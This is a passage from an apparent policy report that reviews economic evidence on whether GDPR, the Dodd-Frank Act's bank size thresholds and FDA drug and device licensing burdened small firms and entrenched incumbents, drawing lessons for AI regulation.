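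Firms' ordinary operating expenses did not rise, but their wage bills and "extra" expenses, an accounting category for costs that don't recur, did. This is consistent with firms updating their computer systems and hiring privacy staff. One-off costs of this kind are largely fixed, so they should weigh most on small firms, especially new ones.

Frey and Presidente's direct evidence that smaller companies bore the main burden of GDPR is weaker than they claim in the paper's summary. They found no difference between large and small firms when they measured size by sales. When they measured it by number of employees, the estimated loss was about two percentage points greater for small firms. When they used total assets, the loss was statistically significant only for small firms, but that doesn't show that the two groups' losses differed significantly. Large, old and productive firms dominate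 the database, which excludes startups without patents. Frey and Presidente urge caution about the size results and do not insist that the link between GDPR and profits is causal.

The effect on profits also seems to have been short-lived, since the estimate is no longer significant from 2019 onward. But the sample for 2019 is only about half its usual size, so a continuing effect would have been harder to detect. Even a temporary loss can matter to a startup, which may run out of money in a bad year that a company with decades of profits could absorb.

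Bessen and co-authors (2020), whom Frey and Presidente cite, provide the closest evidence on AI companies. They studied AI startups, most of them American, and found that those with European customers were significantly more likely to have created a job or moved resources to deal with GDPR. One such job is a large commitment for a team of seven. The finding shows that AI startups bear compliance costs, but not that any of them closed or stayed out of Europe.

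### Venture funding in Europe

Funding is a better measure of the effects on startups, because investors decide which of them enter a market. *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018), the first study of the question, compared technology deals in the EU and the United States from July 2017 to September 2018. After GDPR took effect, the number of EU deals fell by 17.6% and the average amount raised per deal fell by 39.6%, both relative to American deals. The losses were most widespread among ventures up to three years old.

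The deal count is the more reliable of the two figures. About a fifth of the records lacked an amount or a funding type, and a few very large deals dominate the totals. The average European deal in the sample was about $22 million, but half were $1.42 million or less.

Both figures cover only the first four months of the law, and investors may have paused only temporarily. Some might also have hurried to close deals before the deadline, which would exaggerate the later fall. The published version dealt with part of this problem. The economists added a second database and compared the EU with the rest of the world as well as with the United States, according to *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds*, a release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS. They still found a major reduction in monthly deals within a year of enforcement.

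A comparison with the United States also double-counts any money that investors moved there from Europe, but the bias is probably modest. Venture investment over the past decade averaged 0.2% of GDP in the EU and 0.7% in the United States, so the American market is at least three times as large. If Europe lost 10% of its funding and all of it moved to the United States, American funding would rise by about 3% and the estimated loss would be about 13%. European startups still lose the capital that moves, but the move doesn't reduce the number of startups worldwide or necessarily help incumbents.

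### American investors in European startups

Jin and Wagman returned to the question with new co-authors and data for 2014 to 2019 in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025). Comparing Europe with the United States before and after GDPR would also pick up anything else that made Europe less attractive in 2018, such as worries about Brexit. The economists therefore use a triple-difference design, which tests whether the gap widened more in industries that depend heavily on personal data than in industries that do not. If funding in Europe fell by 25% in data-heavy industries and by 10% in the others, while American funding was unchanged in both, they would attribute only the 15-point difference to GDPR.

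They find that in the exposed European industries, funding rounds with American investors and no European ones had a relative decline of 19.2%. American investors also became less likely to lead a round or to invest alone.

Some of the missing rounds may have gone ahead with a European partner. A round that gains a European investor drops out of the 19.2% count even if the startup receives the same amount. In an earlier draft (April 2025), Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025) found that joint deals between American and European investors became about 37% more likely, mainly because Americans joined rounds that Europeans led. This increase partly offset the withdrawal. The draft used a simpler comparison and found that European deals led by American investors fell by about 21% in number and 13% in amount. Deals by European investors also fell, by 13% in number and 4.5% in amount, but neither change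 was statistically significant.

The Washington technology policy think tank ITIF (2025) reported that GDPR had cut American venture investment in the EU by 13%, which matches the amount in the April draft. The 19.2% in the latest version measures something else, so it isn't an updated estimate of the same loss. Neither figure is a fall in total funding for European startups.

The change in who provides the money may still be a handicap. The lead investor usually investigates the company most closely, and foreign investors can bring expertise and contacts abroad. The funding studies show that financing a young technology company became harder in Europe than in the United States, but none of them compares startups with incumbents. Harder financing would have entrenched incumbents only if the missing startups could have taken customers from them, and the studies do not examine that.

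Lower funding also has more than one possible cause. Compliance costs could have made some startups unprofitable, but the law also restricted business models that relied on collecting personal data freely. A startup selling more intrusive advertising would have lost investors even if compliance had cost nothing.

### The missing apps

The most dramatic estimate of GDPR's effect on new products comes from Google's app store. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps from 2016 to 2019. It attributes the exit of about a third of available apps to GDPR and reports that the number of new apps halved in the quarters after the regulation took effect.

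If GDPR caused that fall in entry, the fall would be much stronger evidence than any of the profit data. Two developers can make an app, so a fixed cost of even a few thousand euros could exceed what most apps will ever earn.

Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that the study had mostly measured a clean-up by Google. In December 2017, Google announced that apps would have to support recent versions of Android, and it removed those whose developers did not update them. It was also getting better at detecting copies and removing apps that collected sensitive data without a privacy policy. Google charged developers a one-time $25 fee to join, so ten years of abandoned apps had built up in the store.

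The timing supports this account in part. Google's store lost 116,654 apps in a single day at the end of March 2018, almost two months before the deadline, and another half a million by the end of April. After a pause, the count began to fall again on May 19 and dropped by a further 750,000 by October. Apple's store shrank only from 2.03 million apps to 1.96 million between the second and third quarters of 2018, in line with an existing decline. Europe also accounted for less than 18% of revenue on Google's store. It would be odd for a European law to remove a third of the apps worldwide, since a developer who found GDPR too expensive could have withdrawn from Europe alone.

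But Apple is an imperfect control group, because it charges developers $99 a year and had already been removing outdated apps, so it had fewer marginal apps for any law to drive out. The Oxford researchers also noted that total downloads from Google's store rose by about 16% in the year to the end of 2018. That suggests that most of the lost apps had few users, but it is weak evidence on whether GDPR removed them. And some of Google's new privacy requirements may themselves have been a response to the coming law. Janßen and colleagues considered changes in Google's policies and concluded that they came too early or too late to explain the exits, but the Oxford researchers say they missed the largest change.

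The halving of new apps is harder to dismiss, because deleting old apps doesn't reduce the number of new ones. The Oxford researchers suggest that stricter review kept out copies and other low-quality apps that would once have counted as entrants. This could explain some of the fall, but nobody outside Google has the records to measure how much.

How much the missing apps matter depends on how good they would have been. If developers can predict which ideas will succeed, a new cost deters mainly the weak ones. If they can't, some of the apps that nobody built would have become popular. Janßen and colleagues estimated a model of the market and concluded that, in the long run, GDPR reduces both total app use and the benefit to consumers by about a third. That estimate assumes that GDPR caused the fall in entry, which is disputed because of Google's clean-up. It also leaves out the value of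 privacy. *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*, a summary from NBER, which issued the paper, reports that the apps also became less intrusive.

### Other evidence on innovation

Patents give a more favourable picture of innovation than apps do. Frey and Presidente found no effect on the total number of patents, but firms that relied on technology from EU suppliers filed more privacy-related patents and spent more on research. This is probably because European data services became more expensive or less useful, so their customers developed replacements. The patents may reflect real progress in handling data safely, or just more spending on compliance. Frey and Presidente lean towards the second view. They also cite Blind, Niebel and Rammer (2022), who link GDPR to fewer radical innovations and more incremental ones.

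*Economic research on privacy regulation* (Johnson, 2023) reviews the literature and concludes that most studies find harm to firms, including harm to competition and innovation. Johnson also lists reasons for caution. Control groups are hard to find because GDPR reaches so far beyond Europe, and compliance and enforcement vary. GDPR also changed what researchers can observe. If fewer people let a website record their visits, measured traffic falls even when actual traffic does not.

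Most of these problems affect the size of the estimates more than their direction. The venture studies and the cloud study use different data and different American comparison groups, and both find that European firms lost ground. This is fairly good evidence that young European firms were harmed, but the evidence that fixed compliance costs caused the harm, or that it gave incumbents a lasting advantage, is much weaker.

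### Uncertainty as a rival explanation

Uncertainty about what GDPR required might have hurt small firms more than the rules themselves. In *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation* (Brookings Institution, 2026), Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen argue that the evidence on GDPR is mixed, but that research across several industries consistently finds that unclear or changing rules discourage investment, especially by smaller firms.

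The argument rests on the value of waiting. Suppose a product costs €2 million to build and will earn €3.2 million. Compliance will cost either €0.2 million or €1.8 million, with equal odds, and a regulator will settle the matter in a year. Building now yields an expected profit of €0.2 million, since the average compliance cost is €1 million. A founder who waits can learn the compliance cost first and build only if it is low. That gives an even chance of a €1 million profit, or €0.5 million on average, so waiting is better unless the delay costs more than €0.3 million. If the law had fixed the compliance cost at €1 million from the start, the founder would have built at once. The average cost is the same in both cases, so uncertainty alone accounts for the delay.

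GDPR created a lot of uncertainty. It requires "appropriate technical and organizational measures" to protect data without listing them, and what is appropriate depends on the risk. Startups that relied on Google, Apple or Facebook had to wait for those platforms to choose their own approach, and several of these platforms announced theirs only around the deadline. EU regulators did not clarify which foreign websites counted as targeting Europeans until November 2018.

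Some findings fit this explanation well. American investors, who were further from European regulators and knew less about them, withdrew more than European investors and relied more on local partners to lead deals. In their 2025 draft, Jia and colleagues interpret this pattern as a response to both higher costs and greater uncertainty. The early effects on vendors and profits also faded, as one would expect if firms were learning what the law meant.

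But a one-off cost of setting up new systems would also reduce profits only temporarily, and weak enforcement could explain why the vendors returned. The cloud data suggest a lasting cost, since European firms were still storing far less data than American ones in the second year. Uncertainty could also have lasted that long, because regulators and courts were slow to interpret the law. No GDPR study compares firms that faced the same costs but different degrees of uncertainty, so we can't tell whether costs or uncertainty did more harm.

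The two explanations overlap. A startup that doesn't know what a vague rule requires must pay a lawyer to find out, which is a fixed compliance cost. A large firm also has more projects to invest in while it waits for the rule to become clear. Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen themselves say that uncertainty and fixed costs both tend to fall disproportionately on smaller firms.

Their argument is stronger against the idea that removing rules always helps startups. They were responding to President Trump's order directing the federal government to challenge "burdensome" state AI laws. If a startup must obey a state law while the federal government tries to overturn it, it may have to pay for compliance without knowing whether the law will stay in force.

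Cost and uncertainty need different remedies. An exemption spares small firms the cost if they can easily tell whether they qualify. Detailed guidance and standard forms reduce uncertainty for firms of every size, though a long list of precise requirements may cost more to follow than a short, vague one. GDPR offered small firms few exemptions and, in its first year, little clarity, so its record is a poor guide to how a law with a clear size threshold would affect them.

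## Dodd-Frank: small banks and size thresholds

The Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010 was the main American response to the financial crisis of 2007–2009. Some of its duties applied to every bank, while others began only at $10 billion or $50 billion in assets. Unlike GDPR, the act can therefore provide evidence on both the effects of size thresholds and how small firms fare without an exemption. Congress raised the upper threshold in 2018, allowing researchers to check whether banks' behaviour changed with it.

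### Which duties reached which banks

Dodd-Frank created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which wrote new mortgage rules for lenders of all sizes. Lenders had to check, for example, that borrowers could afford the repayments.

Further duties began at $10 billion in assets. *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say* (Alvero, Ando and Xiao, 2022) lists an annual stress test (a calculation of whether the bank would survive a severe recession), a cap on the fees that merchants pay for debit card transactions, reporting to the CFPB, and a risk committee with independent directors. Banks above $50 billion also had to meet stricter capital and liquidity requirements, undergo more stress tests, and write a yearly plan for winding themselves up if they failed. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for tighter financial regulation, counted 38 banking companies above $50 billion, out of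 about 6,000 banks.

The 2018 Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act relaxed many of these duties. Under rules that regulators finished in 2019, the strictest requirements start at $100 billion in assets and increase at $250 billion and $700 billion. Stress tests no longer apply at $10 billion, but the cap on card fees still does. *Over the Line* (Labonte and Perkins, 2021), a guide written for Congress, reports that banks under $5 billion file simpler quarterly reports and that banks under $3 billion can qualify for less frequent examinations. The median American bank has about $300 million in assets, so most banks have never been near the $10 billion threshold.

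### What compliance costs a small bank

The best-known cost figures come from a survey by the Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS), which represents state bank regulators. Drew Dahl, Andrew Meyer and Michelle Neely analysed the answers of 469 banks for 2014 in the St. Louis Fed's *Scale Matters* (2016). Banks with less than $100 million in assets spent an average of $163,800 on compliance, or 8.7% of their noninterest expenses (salaries and other running costs, excluding interest). Banks with $1 billion to $10 billion in assets spent an average of $1.8 million, or 2.9%.

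The relative burden was three times as heavy at the smallest banks, but compliance isn't purely a fixed cost, since the larger banks spent eleven times as much in dollars. A fixed cost of about $113,000 a year, plus 2.7 cents per dollar of noninterest expenses, would roughly reproduce both averages. Under this formula, the fixed cost makes up about two thirds of compliance spending at the smallest banks and 6% at the larger ones. These shares are only rough estimates, because other formulas would fit the two averages equally well.

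Trebbi and colleagues found that the smallest firms across the whole economy have the lightest regulatory burden. Banking probably differs because much of its regulation applies to banks of every size.

Dahl and his co-authors found no sign in confidential ratings by bank examiners that larger banks spent less because they complied less well. They acknowledged that small banks have a reason to exaggerate their costs and that the banks that answered may not be typical. They also dropped banks that reported no compliance costs, which may have raised the averages. The larger problem for judging Dodd-Frank is that bankers reported the cost of all banking regulation in a single year, so the figures don't show how much the 2010 act added.

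Later surveys also find a heavier compliance burden at smaller banks, but a narrower gap. For 2014 to 2016, CSBS's *Smaller banks have greater compliance burden, according to St. Louis Fed Report* gives nearly 10% for banks under $100 million and just over 5% for those with $1 billion to $10 billion, a ratio of about two rather than three. *Do Banking Regulations Disproportionately Impact Smaller Community Banks?* (Siems 2025) uses ten annual surveys, from 2015 to 2024. The smallest quarter of responding banks attributed between 11.0% and 15.5% of their personnel expenses to compliance, depending on the year, and the largest quarter between 5.6% and 9.6%. The difference was statistically significant every year. Data processing, accounting and consulting costs showed the same pattern, but legal costs did not show it consistently.

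Only about one bank in ten answered these surveys. The "largest" quarter in 2024 began at $922 million in assets, so the comparison is between very small banks and somewhat bigger ones, without the giants. Regulatory relief for small banks in 2018 had no obvious effect on the gap in personnel costs, which was widest in 2019. Siems and Ross add in *Too Small to Scale* that bankers may differ on which costs they count as compliance and which as operations, and that the data show only a correlation.

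A before-and-after comparison gives better evidence about the act itself. Siems cites Cyree (2016), who followed banking companies with less than $5 billion in assets from 1991 to 2014. After Dodd-Frank, these companies had more staff, higher salary costs, fewer loans per employee and lower pre-tax returns. Near-zero interest rates also reduced returns in the years after the act, so the extra staff are better evidence of compliance costs than the lower returns.

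### Did the act shrink community banks?

*The State and Fate of Community Banking* (Lux and Greene, 2015) found that community banks, defined as those with less than $10 billion in assets, lost 6% of their share of US banking assets between mid-2006 and mid-2010, and more than 12% over the next four years. Banks with $1 billion or less in assets lost 19% of their share over those same four years. Lux and Greene concluded that complex, uncoordinated regulation was speeding up consolidation. Lux (2015) drew on this research in testimony at a September 2015 House subcommittee hearing titled "How Dodd-Frank is Crippling Small Lenders and Access to Capital".

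Their comparison looks different over a longer period, because community banks lost share faster in the dozen years before the crisis than after Dodd-Frank. They held about 41% of banking assets in 1994 and 18% in 2014. Combined with the later figures, this implies that their share shrank by roughly 5% a year from 1994 to 2006, 1.5% a year from 2006 to 2010, and 3% a year after the act. Part of the earlier decline followed deregulation, because a 1994 law let banks merge across state lines from 1997 even where state law forbade it. Economies of scale also encouraged mergers.

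The biggest banks don't appear to have gained from community banks' decline after 2010. According to Lux and Greene, the five largest held nearly the same share of assets in 2014 as just before the act. Community banks therefore lost share mainly to the other 95 or so banks with more than $10 billion in assets, all of which had extra duties under Dodd-Frank.

Some of the loss may also come from how community banks are defined. Suppose they hold $2 trillion of an industry total of $10 trillion, and ten of them grow from $9.5 billion to $10.5 billion. The community banks' share drops from 20% to 19%, although no bank has closed or shrunk.

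Home mortgages provide a closer test because the new mortgage rules covered lenders of every size. Community banks held about 25% of this market in both 2010 and 2014. But the share held by those with $1 billion or less in assets fell from 13.7% to 12.4%, while the share held by those with $1 billion to $10 billion rose from 11.2% to 12.6%. A fixed compliance cost should produce this kind of shift. However, the main mortgage rules took effect only in January 2014, so they can explain the shift only if banks reacted in advance. Some did, as over a third of community banks said in a 2014 Mercatus Center survey that they had already hired staff because of CFPB rules.

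Community banks' farm loans, by contrast, grew by 23% between 2010 and 2014, while those of the five largest banks shrank. Lending to farmers depends on knowing the land and the borrower, and the compliance burden did not stop small banks from expanding it.

Small banks can also leave the market by selling themselves. Banking Exchange reported that 85% of bankers in one round of the CSBS survey said regulatory costs were important when they considered acquisition offers. Regulation is therefore one plausible reason to sell, but the answers don't show how many banks would have stayed independent without it.

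### Why new banks stopped opening

An average of more than 130 new banks opened each year between 1976 and 2009, but only four opened in total over the next six years. If Dodd-Frank caused this collapse, it would be one of the clearest known cases of regulation closing a market to newcomers. In *Where Are All the New Banks?*, Adams and Gramlich (2014) tested that explanation against the alternative that the weak economy and low interest rates of those years were responsible.

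Low interest rates hurt new banks in particular. An established bank still earns interest on loans it made when rates were higher, but a new one has only new loans and keeps much of its money in short-term deposits with other banks. Between 1984 and 2013, new banks' interest margins closely followed the Federal Reserve's main rate, with a correlation of 0.92.

The two Federal Reserve economists estimated how likely a new bank was to open in each American county each year, given interest rates, population, incomes, unemployment and residents' credit records. The model also had an on–off variable for each major change in banking law, including one for 2010 onwards. It predicted 136 new banks for 2006, and 34 under the economic conditions of 2013 with the 2010 variable switched off. About 75% of the decline would therefore have happened without any new rules.

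The weak economy and whatever else changed in 2010 would each have stopped most founders on its own, so it doesn't follow that regulation caused the other 25%. When Adams and Gramlich kept the healthy economy of 2006 and switched on the 2010 variable, the predicted number of new banks fell from 136 to 9, a drop of 94%. The effects multiply rather than add. The weak economy leaves a quarter of the 136 banks, and the other changes leave about 6% of that quarter, or roughly two banks.

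The 94% also does not isolate the effect of Dodd-Frank, because the 2010 variable captures everything that changed around then, including investors' new fear of banking, any special effect of near-zero interest rates, and rules from outside the act. In 2009, for instance, the federal deposit insurer extended the period during which a new bank must follow its approved business plan from three years to seven. Adams and Gramlich say that regulation alone could account for anywhere from none to more than 90% of the decline.

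Two other facts in their data suggest that regulation wasn't the only cause. Existing banks also sharply reduced their expansion into new local markets, which rules that apply only to new banks cannot explain. And noninterest expenses did not visibly rise relative to assets, even at small banks, which is hard to reconcile with Cyree's evidence on salaries unless banks cut other spending.

Higher interest rates have since provided a test. The Federal Reserve's rate passed 5% in 2023 and small banks' income rose, but only nine new banks opened that year. *Determinants of De Novo Bank Formation* (Jones, Myers and Wilkinson, 2026) concludes from data for 1960 to 2023 that technology is now the main obstacle. Online banking lets an existing bank serve a distant town without a branch, so it can take the customers that a new local bank would have needed. The paper's model predicts 16 new banks for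 2023, and 13 more with a large cut in both the volume of federal regulation and the capital a bank needs to open, though the paper's conclusion puts the increase at five or six. Even the higher total of 29 is far below the average of 185 a year between 1960 and 2006.

There are reasons to doubt the technology result. Jones and colleagues measure technology by national spending on computers and software, which has a strong upward trend. With 64 yearly observations, its effect is hard to separate from that of anything else that grew steadily, including the stock of banking rules. They measure regulation by pages in the Federal Register, which covers the whole economy, not just banking. A gradual trend also poorly explains why new bank formation stopped so suddenly. Until the 2007–2009 recession, new banks had recovered to about 2.5% of all banks after every downturn. Regulation probably deterred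 some founders, but no study has established how many, and repealing Dodd-Frank would probably not restore the old rate of entry.

### Banks that stop short of a threshold

The effects of the size thresholds are easier to identify. *Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds* (Bouwman, Hu and Johnson, 2018) found that banks just below a threshold increased their assets and loans more slowly than other banks and charged borrowers higher interest rates. Borrowers therefore seem to have paid part of the cost, even at banks to which the extra duties never applied.

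*Accounting-based thresholds and growth decisions in the banking industry* finds that banks grew more slowly as they approached $10 billion in assets, mainly by limiting deposit growth, and then grew faster as they crossed it, mainly by buying other banks. This makes sense if most of the new costs are fixed, because a bank with $13 billion in assets can bear them more easily than one with $10.1 billion. A threshold can therefore encourage mergers, an effect that would not show up in a count of banks just below it.

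Alvero and colleagues found clear bunching just below $10 billion in assets. Before Dodd-Frank, there were 109 banks with $10 billion to $11 billion for every 100 with $9 billion to $10 billion. Afterwards there were 42. They also found bunching at $50 billion but no such change at $20 billion or $40 billion, so a preference for round numbers can't explain the pattern. An earlier post on Liberty Street Economics (2016), the New York Fed's research blog, found banks avoiding the $10 billion threshold but no systematic evidence of avoidance at the higher ones, where there are far fewer banks to study.

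Much smaller banks also respond to thresholds. *Strategically Staying Small* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022) reports that banks have bunched just below $250 million, the size at which an older law, the Community Reinvestment Act, subjected them to a stricter review of their lending.

### Computing a cost from the growth a bank gives up

A bank that limits its growth to avoid a rule gives up some profit, so the rule must cost it at least that much. Alvero and colleagues use this reasoning to estimate the cost of regulatory duties without asking the banks.

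In their model, a bank must pay more for funds as it grows, so its profit margin narrows. Its natural size is the one that maximizes its profit. A bank with a natural size of $11 billion that earns 1.6% of assets, the average in their data, makes $176 million a year. If it stops at $10 billion, it pays less for funds and its margin widens to about 1.75%, so it earns just over $175 million, about $750,000 less. A bank with a natural size of $12 billion would lose about $2.8 million a year by stopping there. If the first bank stays below the $10 billion threshold and the second crosses it, the extra duties cost roughly between $750,000 and $2.8 million a year.

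In general, let *d* be the natural logarithm of the ratio of a bank's natural size to the threshold. Stopping at the threshold multiplies the bank's size by *e*^(−*d*) and its margin by (1 + *d*), so the bank gives up a fraction 1 − (1 + *d*)*e*^(−*d*) of its profit. For the bank that is indifferent between stopping and crossing, this fraction equals the cost of the duties. The economists can't observe a bank's natural size directly, so they infer it from the overall distribution of bank sizes, which is smooth except near the thresholds. The more banks are missing just above a threshold, the further above it the indifferent bank's natural size must be.

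A bank that would grow to about $11 billion in assets without the $10 billion threshold is indifferent between crossing it and staying below it. The duties that begin at $10 billion cost a bank 0.41% of its yearly profit, and those that begin at $50 billion cost another 0.11%. A bank with $50 billion in assets therefore loses 0.52% of its profit, or $4.16 million a year, which is about the salaries of 52 compliance officers.

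Industry surveys report much higher costs, from 1.8% to 9.9% of profit. Alvero and colleagues suspect that banks inflate their answers to win lighter rules, and some probably do. But the surveys also cover duties that apply to every bank, and estimates based on bunching cannot measure the cost of those duties because no bank can avoid them by staying small.

The low estimate also depends on the model's assumption that the last billion dollars of growth adds almost nothing to profit. If that billion had earned as much per dollar as the rest of the bank, giving it up would have reduced profit by about 9%, close to the highest survey figure. The assumption is reasonable for a bank that has nearly reached its natural size, but much less so for a fast-growing bank that expects to reach $30 billion and would lose far more by stopping at $10 billion.

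### What happened when the threshold moved

After the 2018 law, Alvero and colleagues' estimate fell by about half at $10 billion and almost to zero at $50 billion, though they had only one year of data. The Cleveland Fed's *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks* (2026) extends the evidence to 2023. Bunching below $50 billion faded after the threshold was removed, and banks grew past that size about twice as often as before. New bunching appeared just below $100 billion and, to a lesser extent, below $250 billion.

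The bunching largely moved with the threshold, so the rules almost certainly caused it. The increase in banks growing past $50 billion is less clear evidence, because pandemic aid increased deposits and inflation raised the dollar value of assets in the same years.

The new thresholds did not stop banks from growing past them. Five banks passed $100 billion after the change, compared with four in the earlier part of the study period, and four passed $250 billion, compared with two. These numbers are too small to show whether the thresholds delayed any banks.

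### Rules for every bank and rules above a threshold

Alvero and colleagues estimate that the duties that began at $10 billion in assets cost companies a fraction of a percent of profit, and those companies had thousands of times the assets of the smallest banks. A duty that applies to every bank can burden the smallest ones far more. Lux and Greene cite a Minneapolis Fed simulation of banks with less than $50 million in assets, in which hiring two more people made a third of them unprofitable. There were 682 banks of that size in 2014. A higher threshold for stress tests would have done nothing for most of them, but an exemption that saved them one salary would have helped a great deal.

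Rules that apply only to larger firms can still help the very largest. When Alvero and colleagues simulated the banking industry with and without the Dodd-Frank thresholds, banks above $50 billion had a larger market share with the thresholds, even though they had the most duties. Mid-sized banks limited their growth to stay below the thresholds, and slightly fewer new banks entered because founders expected to face the same costs if they grew. This entrenchment was very small, since the number of banks fell by only 0.18%. The simulation leaves out the duties that applied to all banks, so it doesn't show whether Dodd-Frank as a whole favoured incumbents.

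An exemption also loses value if lawmakers never update its threshold, and Labonte and Perkins point out that most bank thresholds do not rise with inflation. At 3% inflation, a fixed $10 billion threshold loses about a quarter of its real value in ten years, and banks that have not grown in real terms begin to cross it. In September 2025 CSBS argued that adjusting outdated thresholds would help community banks. a16z makes a similar objection to fixed training-compute thresholds for AI, although computing power becomes cheaper much faster than the dollar loses value.

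## Drug and device approval: small firms under a licensing system

Under a licensing system, a firm can't sell a product until a regulator approves it, whereas data protection law and bank rules let a firm do business while it complies. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) runs a licensing system for medicines and the riskier medical devices. It is the strictest model that people commonly propose for AI, and economists have studied its effects on small firms for about fifty years.

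### What approval before sale costs

A company with a new medicine first tests it in the laboratory and in animals. ITIF's *Streamlining Drug Approvals Without Compromising Safety* (2025) estimates that this stage takes up to six years, followed by up to nine years of trials in people. Phase I trials mostly check safety in a small group, Phase II trials test for signs that the drug works, and Phase III trials measure its benefits and harms in many more patients. The company then applies to the FDA for approval and pays a fee of more than $4 million. The FDA's review can take over a year.

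RTTNews' *Novel Drugs Approved By The FDA In 2025* counts 46 approvals that year, while the FDA's *Advancing Health Through Innovation* counts 19 letters turning down applications for 18 novel drugs. A refusal is often not final. A large company can fix its application and try again, but a startup with one product may run out of money first.

Licensing costs arise for each product, whereas the yearly compliance costs of a bank or a website arise for each firm. If approval costs $100 million per drug, a company that launches ten drugs pays $1 billion and a company that launches one pays $100 million, so the larger company has no advantage per drug. The cost per patient depends on the size of the drug's market. It is $10,000 for a drug that 10,000 people need and $100 for a drug that a million people need.

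Small firms struggle with licensing mainly because they must pay before they earn anything, and because most products fail. Grabowski and Vernon (1977), in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs*, cite data showing that fewer than 10% of the drugs that entered human testing after 1962 reached the market. If each drug has a one-in-ten chance, a company with 30 independent candidates has a 96% chance of at least one success, compared with 10% for a startup with one candidate. Delay adds to the cost, since a startup that spends $5 million a year on salaries must raise another $5 million for each extra year it waits.

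### The 1962 drug amendments

Under a 1938 US law, a company could sell a new drug unless the FDA rejected it as unsafe within 180 days. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused birth defects in Europe, Congress removed the time limit, required companies to prove that their drugs worked, and gave the FDA control over how they tested them.

Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, found that the number of new drugs (chemical formulas not previously on the market) fell from an average of 41.5 a year in 1951–62 to 16.1 a year in 1963–70. Peltzman estimated how the flow of new drugs before 1962 had depended on prescriptions sold, spending on doctors and the stock of existing drugs, then used this model to predict the flow after 1962. It predicted 41 new drugs a year, so Peltzman attributed the entire drop to the 1962 amendments.

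That conclusion rests on only 15 yearly observations. The number of new drugs had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. The model attributes that drop to weak demand and predicts a recovery. If chemists had instead been running out of easy discoveries, some of the later shortage would have happened even without the law.

Britain offers a rough check, since a shortage of discoveries should have affected both countries. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61 but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71, a 54% fall in the ratio. Peltzman's model implies a fall of 66% for the later years. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas also compared the two countries and estimated that regulation roughly doubled the cost of producing a new drug in the United States. The law probably caused a large part of the decline, though perhaps not all of it.

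Peltzman's count doesn't show which firms lost. The following figures come from Grabowski and Vernon, who measured innovation by the sales of new drugs in their first three full years.

| | 1957–61 | 1962–66 | 1967–71 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drugs | 233 | 93 | 76 |
| Firms that introduced at least one | 51 | 34 | 23 |
| Four largest firms' share of innovation | 24.0% | 25.0% | 48.7% |
| Four largest firms' share of all drug sales | 26.5% | 24.0% | 26.1% |

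The number of innovating firms would have fallen even if regulation had affected every firm equally, because a firm that used to launch one drug every five years will often launch none when the total drops by two thirds. The four largest firms' share of innovation is stronger evidence of an unequal effect. It doubled, but only in the last period, and with 76 drugs in all, a few best-sellers could account for much of the increase. Those four firms' share of total sales hadn't changed by 1971, but older drugs still made up most of those sales, so a change might have taken longer to appear.

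The average new drug also had higher sales after the law, about $9.6 million in its first three years compared with $5.2 million before. A fixed cost per product should have this effect, because it removes drugs with small markets first. Peltzman looked for the same pattern in prescriptions and found no strong evidence of it.

Large multinationals could get around the delay by launching a drug in Britain, earning money and learning from its use there while the FDA was still reviewing it. In 1960–62, about a tenth of the American discoveries launched in Britain reached the United States later or not at all. By 1972–74, almost two thirds did. A firm with no foreign business had to find a licensee abroad, which took time and money. The shift toward launching in Britain first also makes the British comparison less reliable, because it moved some launches from the United States to Britain.

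*Regulation and Firm Size* (Thomas 1990) comes closest to confirming the whole entrenchment argument. Using British productivity trends as the control, Thomas found that FDA regulation severely reduced the research productivity of smaller American drug firms. The largest firms lost only a little productivity, and reduced competition raised their sales by more than enough to compensate. Salop and Scheffman's model predicts that incumbents can gain from a rule that raises their own costs, and here they apparently did. Thomas measured size by research spending, so the result covers only small firms that were already doing research and leaves out would-be founders who never started a firm.

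### Why the FDA reviews some firms' drugs faster

Larger firms have also tended to get their drugs through review sooner. *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?* (Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues, 2004) tested whether political influence explained this, using data on 766 drugs submitted between 1979 and 2000, including many that the FDA hadn't approved. It found no consistent evidence that firms with more political influence, measured for instance by lobbying budgets, got faster decisions.

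Familiarity explained more, between 30% and 55% of the large firms' advantage. Withdrawing an unsafe drug doesn't undo the damage to the FDA's reputation from having approved it, so the agency gains from waiting whenever more information might change its decision. Officials need less information about a company whose work they have seen many times. Carpenter and colleagues argue that a familiar firm can keep this advantage even with a slightly below-average safety record, because officials know what to expect from it.

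Early entry was the other main factor, and together with familiarity it explained as much as 70% of the advantage. Patients with no treatment put heavy pressure on the FDA, and much of that pressure disappears once the first effective drug arrives. After the FDA approved the AIDS drug AZT in 1987, later and arguably better AIDS drugs waited longer, at least until 1992. *Early Entrant Protection in Approval Regulation* (Zucker 2010) presents a model in which later drugs wait longer even when they improve on the first. Regulatory capture can produce the same pattern, so a faster review for the first entrant doesn't show that officials are trying to favour any firm.

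Early entry favours whichever firm is first to treat a disease, so a startup can gain from it while a large company that arrives third loses. Familiarity favours incumbents whatever the product, and would even if every official were honest. But that advantage may not be permanent under licensing. Carpenter and colleagues cite Olson (1999), who found that the advantage of established firms had disappeared in more recent FDA reviews.

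### Devices: the first firm waits longest

Medical devices show the opposite pattern. Stern's *Innovation under regulatory uncertainty* (2017) found that the first device in a new category spends 7.2 months, or 34%, longer in review than those that follow. By Stern's rough estimate, the delay costs a company at least 7% of its total spending to launch a high-risk device. Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs and Opportunities of Medical Tech Regulation* reports that the delay also uses up 16% to 21% of the time a pioneer can expect to have the market to itself.

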